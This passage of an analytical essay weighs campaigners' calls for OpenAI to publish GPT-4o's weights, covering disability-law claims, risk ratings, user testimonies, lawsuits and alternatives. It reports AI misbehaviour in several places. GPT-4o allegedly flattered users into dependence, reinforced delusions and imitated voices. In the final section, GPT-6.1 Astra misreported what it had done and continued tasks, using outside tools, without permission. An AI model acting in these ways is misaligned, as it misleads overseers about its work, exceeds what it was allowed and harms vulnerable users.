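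Damore also argues that removing GPT-4o may violate US disability law, because some autistic people and others used it as assistive technology. She cites Section 508, which covers technology used by federal agencies, not a company's consumer products, and Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers businesses open to the public. Courts disagree about whether Title III applies to services that exist only online, and its regulations do not generally require a shop to stock special goods for disabled customers. Even a successful claim would be more likely to restore access than to make OpenAI publish the weights.

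The campaigners mostly cite other AI companies as precedents, and these suit their case better than abandonware does. In *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, Damore (2026) points to xAI's release of Grok-1 and a later Grok model, which shows that a company can publish a large model it once kept private. *Save GPT-4o* cites Anthropic's promise to preserve its models, but that promise supports only the request not to delete GPT-4o.

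### How OpenAI would probably react to a leak

OpenAI would almost certainly act against a third-party release of GPT-4o, and it has more reason to do so than most developers. It would not want strangers running a model that is the subject of lawsuits. GPT-4o is also so popular that copies would spread quickly and attract press coverage.

If OpenAI published the weights itself, the licence would decide who could use them. At 200 to 500 billion weights of two bytes each, GPT-4o would take up 400 gigabytes to a terabyte, so few of its admirers could run it at home and most would need a company to run it for them. Apache 2.0 would let a company charge for this, but the non-commercial research licence proposed in *Save GPT-4o* would not. It might not even cover a person who only wanted to chat. Supporters who want their old companion back should therefore prefer the coalition's proposal.

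### Applying the age test

GPT-4o passes the age test easily. The table shows each version's age in December 2026 minus the current gap between open-weight and closed models. The difference is roughly how many months ago open-weight models caught up with that version.

| Version | Age in months | After subtracting 3 (general ability) | After subtracting 6 to 7 (cybersecurity) | After subtracting 10 (cautious figure) |
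|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 31 | 28 | 24 to 25 | 21 |
| March 2025 | 20 | 17 | 13 to 14 | 10 |

The figures for the March 2025 version are probably too low, because GPT-4o had fallen behind the best closed models before then. OpenAI and its competitors already offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and were better at mathematics and programming.

Meta presented its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B as competitive with GPT-4o in July 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is better at reasoning than GPT-4o. A criminal who wanted help with programming or biology would therefore gain almost nothing from GPT-4o.

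The model's voice needs a separate check. OpenAI disclosed in the system card, its August 2024 safety report, that GPT-4o had occasionally imitated a user's voice during testing. The company limited the model to a few approved voices and used a separate program to block any others, but that program would not come with the weights.

In its press release, the #keep4o movement asks only for "text-only weights", which would be a partial solution. But OpenAI trained one network to handle text, images and sound together. The company would have to find out whether it could remove the audio abilities without changing how the model writes, and whether other people could restore them.

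### What the 2024 system card covers

The coalition argues that OpenAI should publish GPT-4o because the system card rated it a low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy (the ability to act without human help). The card does give those ratings, but it also includes a fourth category, persuasion. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low for persuasion and its text slightly above the threshold for medium. It classified the model as a medium risk overall because the overall rating is the highest of the four.

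The missing rating does not seriously weaken the coalition's case. In OpenAI's tests of changes in political opinion, GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive overall than text written by people, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a medium-risk model, and in 2025 the company stopped using persuasion as one of its main risk categories.

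The card's date is a bigger problem, because OpenAI published it seven months before introducing the version the coalition wants and updated the model several times in between. A supplement added in March 2025 covers only image generation. In the card, OpenAI also assessed a hosted model with safeguards around it, and it acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that published weights carry different risks.

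The card also contains an early warning about emotional attachment. OpenAI reported that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and said the subject needed more study. It did not rate this risk, so the card's low ratings cannot settle the main dispute about GPT-4o.

The age test gives the coalition a better argument about weapons and hacking because it compares the model with what people can download now. Neither the test nor the card addresses the complaint about vulnerable users.

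### Users it helped and users it may have harmed

Many people say GPT-4o improved their lives. In testimonies Damore collected, a volunteer teacher used it as an "interpreter" for teenagers who could not speak, and a copywriter said a psychologist had noticed the improvement in her health. Autistic users have described using the model to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

The #keep4o movement also surveyed 604 people. Among those who used GPT-4o for accessibility, 47% said their therapist viewed this use positively, and none reported a negative view. Only 1% of users said their social lives had got worse. These results are weak evidence of the model's overall effect. Campaigners helped to run the survey, people who disliked GPT-4o had little reason to take part, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may not recognise it. But the survey and the testimonies make it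 hard to dismiss the benefits altogether.

The lawsuits describe the opposite experience. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought more than half of the thirteen cases, alleges that GPT-4o flattered users to win their trust and made them emotionally dependent. It says the model encouraged some young people to kill themselves and led some adults to lose touch with reality, and that OpenAI knew of the danger before launch. OpenAI disputes these claims. In the case over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

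OpenAI has admitted one fault, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users said. It withdrew the update within days. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before that update, when the March version was already in service. The dates therefore do not support the argument that the update caused the harm and the March version is safe.

GPT-4o's benefits and harms may have the same cause, since a model that responds warmly and rarely contradicts people could comfort a grieving person and also reinforce a delusion. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often each happens. Supporters object to OpenAI switching users to a more cautious model, because this often interrupted harmless conversations. But the switching may also have protected some people in crisis, and it would disappear if OpenAI published the weights. Companies could then build companion apps on GPT-4o and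 offer them to teenagers.

People can already build such apps with other open-weight models, as supporters could point out, but this reply conflicts with their claim that nothing else can replace GPT-4o. If GPT-4o affects its users in a way no other model does, releasing it adds a risk that other models do not. Otherwise, its users lose less by moving to a model they can already download. The truth may lie in between. OpenAI could test this by presenting the March version and several popular open-weight models with the same simulated users in distress, then comparing how often each model encourages a delusion or discourages the person from seeking help. If GPT-4o did no worse, the strongest objection to publishing it would be much weaker.

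### What OpenAI could offer instead

OpenAI could grant the coalition's smaller request immediately and at little cost. The lawsuits already partly protect GPT-4o, because parties to a US case must keep relevant evidence, which probably includes the weights of the model in dispute. That duty ends with the cases, so a public promise to keep the weights would still be useful. The promise should name the March 2025 version, which has no dated copy in the API.

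Supervised access would let independent psychologists test the claims about dependence and let medical researchers repeat old studies. Both the plaintiffs and OpenAI have an interest in what the psychologists find, so an outside panel should choose the projects.

Most people who signed petitions want to talk to the model, which only continued access would allow. GPT-4o is one of the few retired models popular enough for subscriptions to cover its running costs. If the 23,930 people who signed the largest petition each paid $20 a month, that would bring in about $5.7 million a year. At the rental price used earlier for Grok 2, this would pay for about 41 eight-processor servers, or one for every 580 people. OpenAI could restrict the service to adults and keep a less intrusive version of its safety switching. But it would still be offering a product that it is defending in court, which may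 be the main reason it refuses.

OpenAI therefore has a reasonable case for publishing a text-only GPT-4o later, if the model passes the comparison on vulnerable users and the company resolves the German copyright problem. Until then, storage and controlled access would meet most of the campaign's aims. A third-party release would be unlawful, would skip both checks and could not be undone.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra gets a different answer

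On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal by saying the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

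OpenAI never offered GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so it is a cancelled model and not a retired one. No customer depends on it and no published study used it. (OpenAI does sell other models numbered 6.1, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, so a proposal needs to give the full name.)

It also fails the age test. Even if it only matched the best public models in late September, it was little more than two months old in early December, less than either gap. The cybersecurity gap matters more here. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing that model. Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing difficult tasks on its own, and anyone with its weights could run it without those safeguards.

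Waiting a year would solve only part of the problem. Open-weight models may well have overtaken GPT-6.1 Astra by then, but Astra would still mislead its users and exceed its instructions. Those faults are a good reason for OpenAI to preserve the weights and let outside safety researchers study them under supervision. They are also a reason for OpenAI not to publish the model, whereas with GPT-4o the company could reasonably decide either way once it had done the tests.
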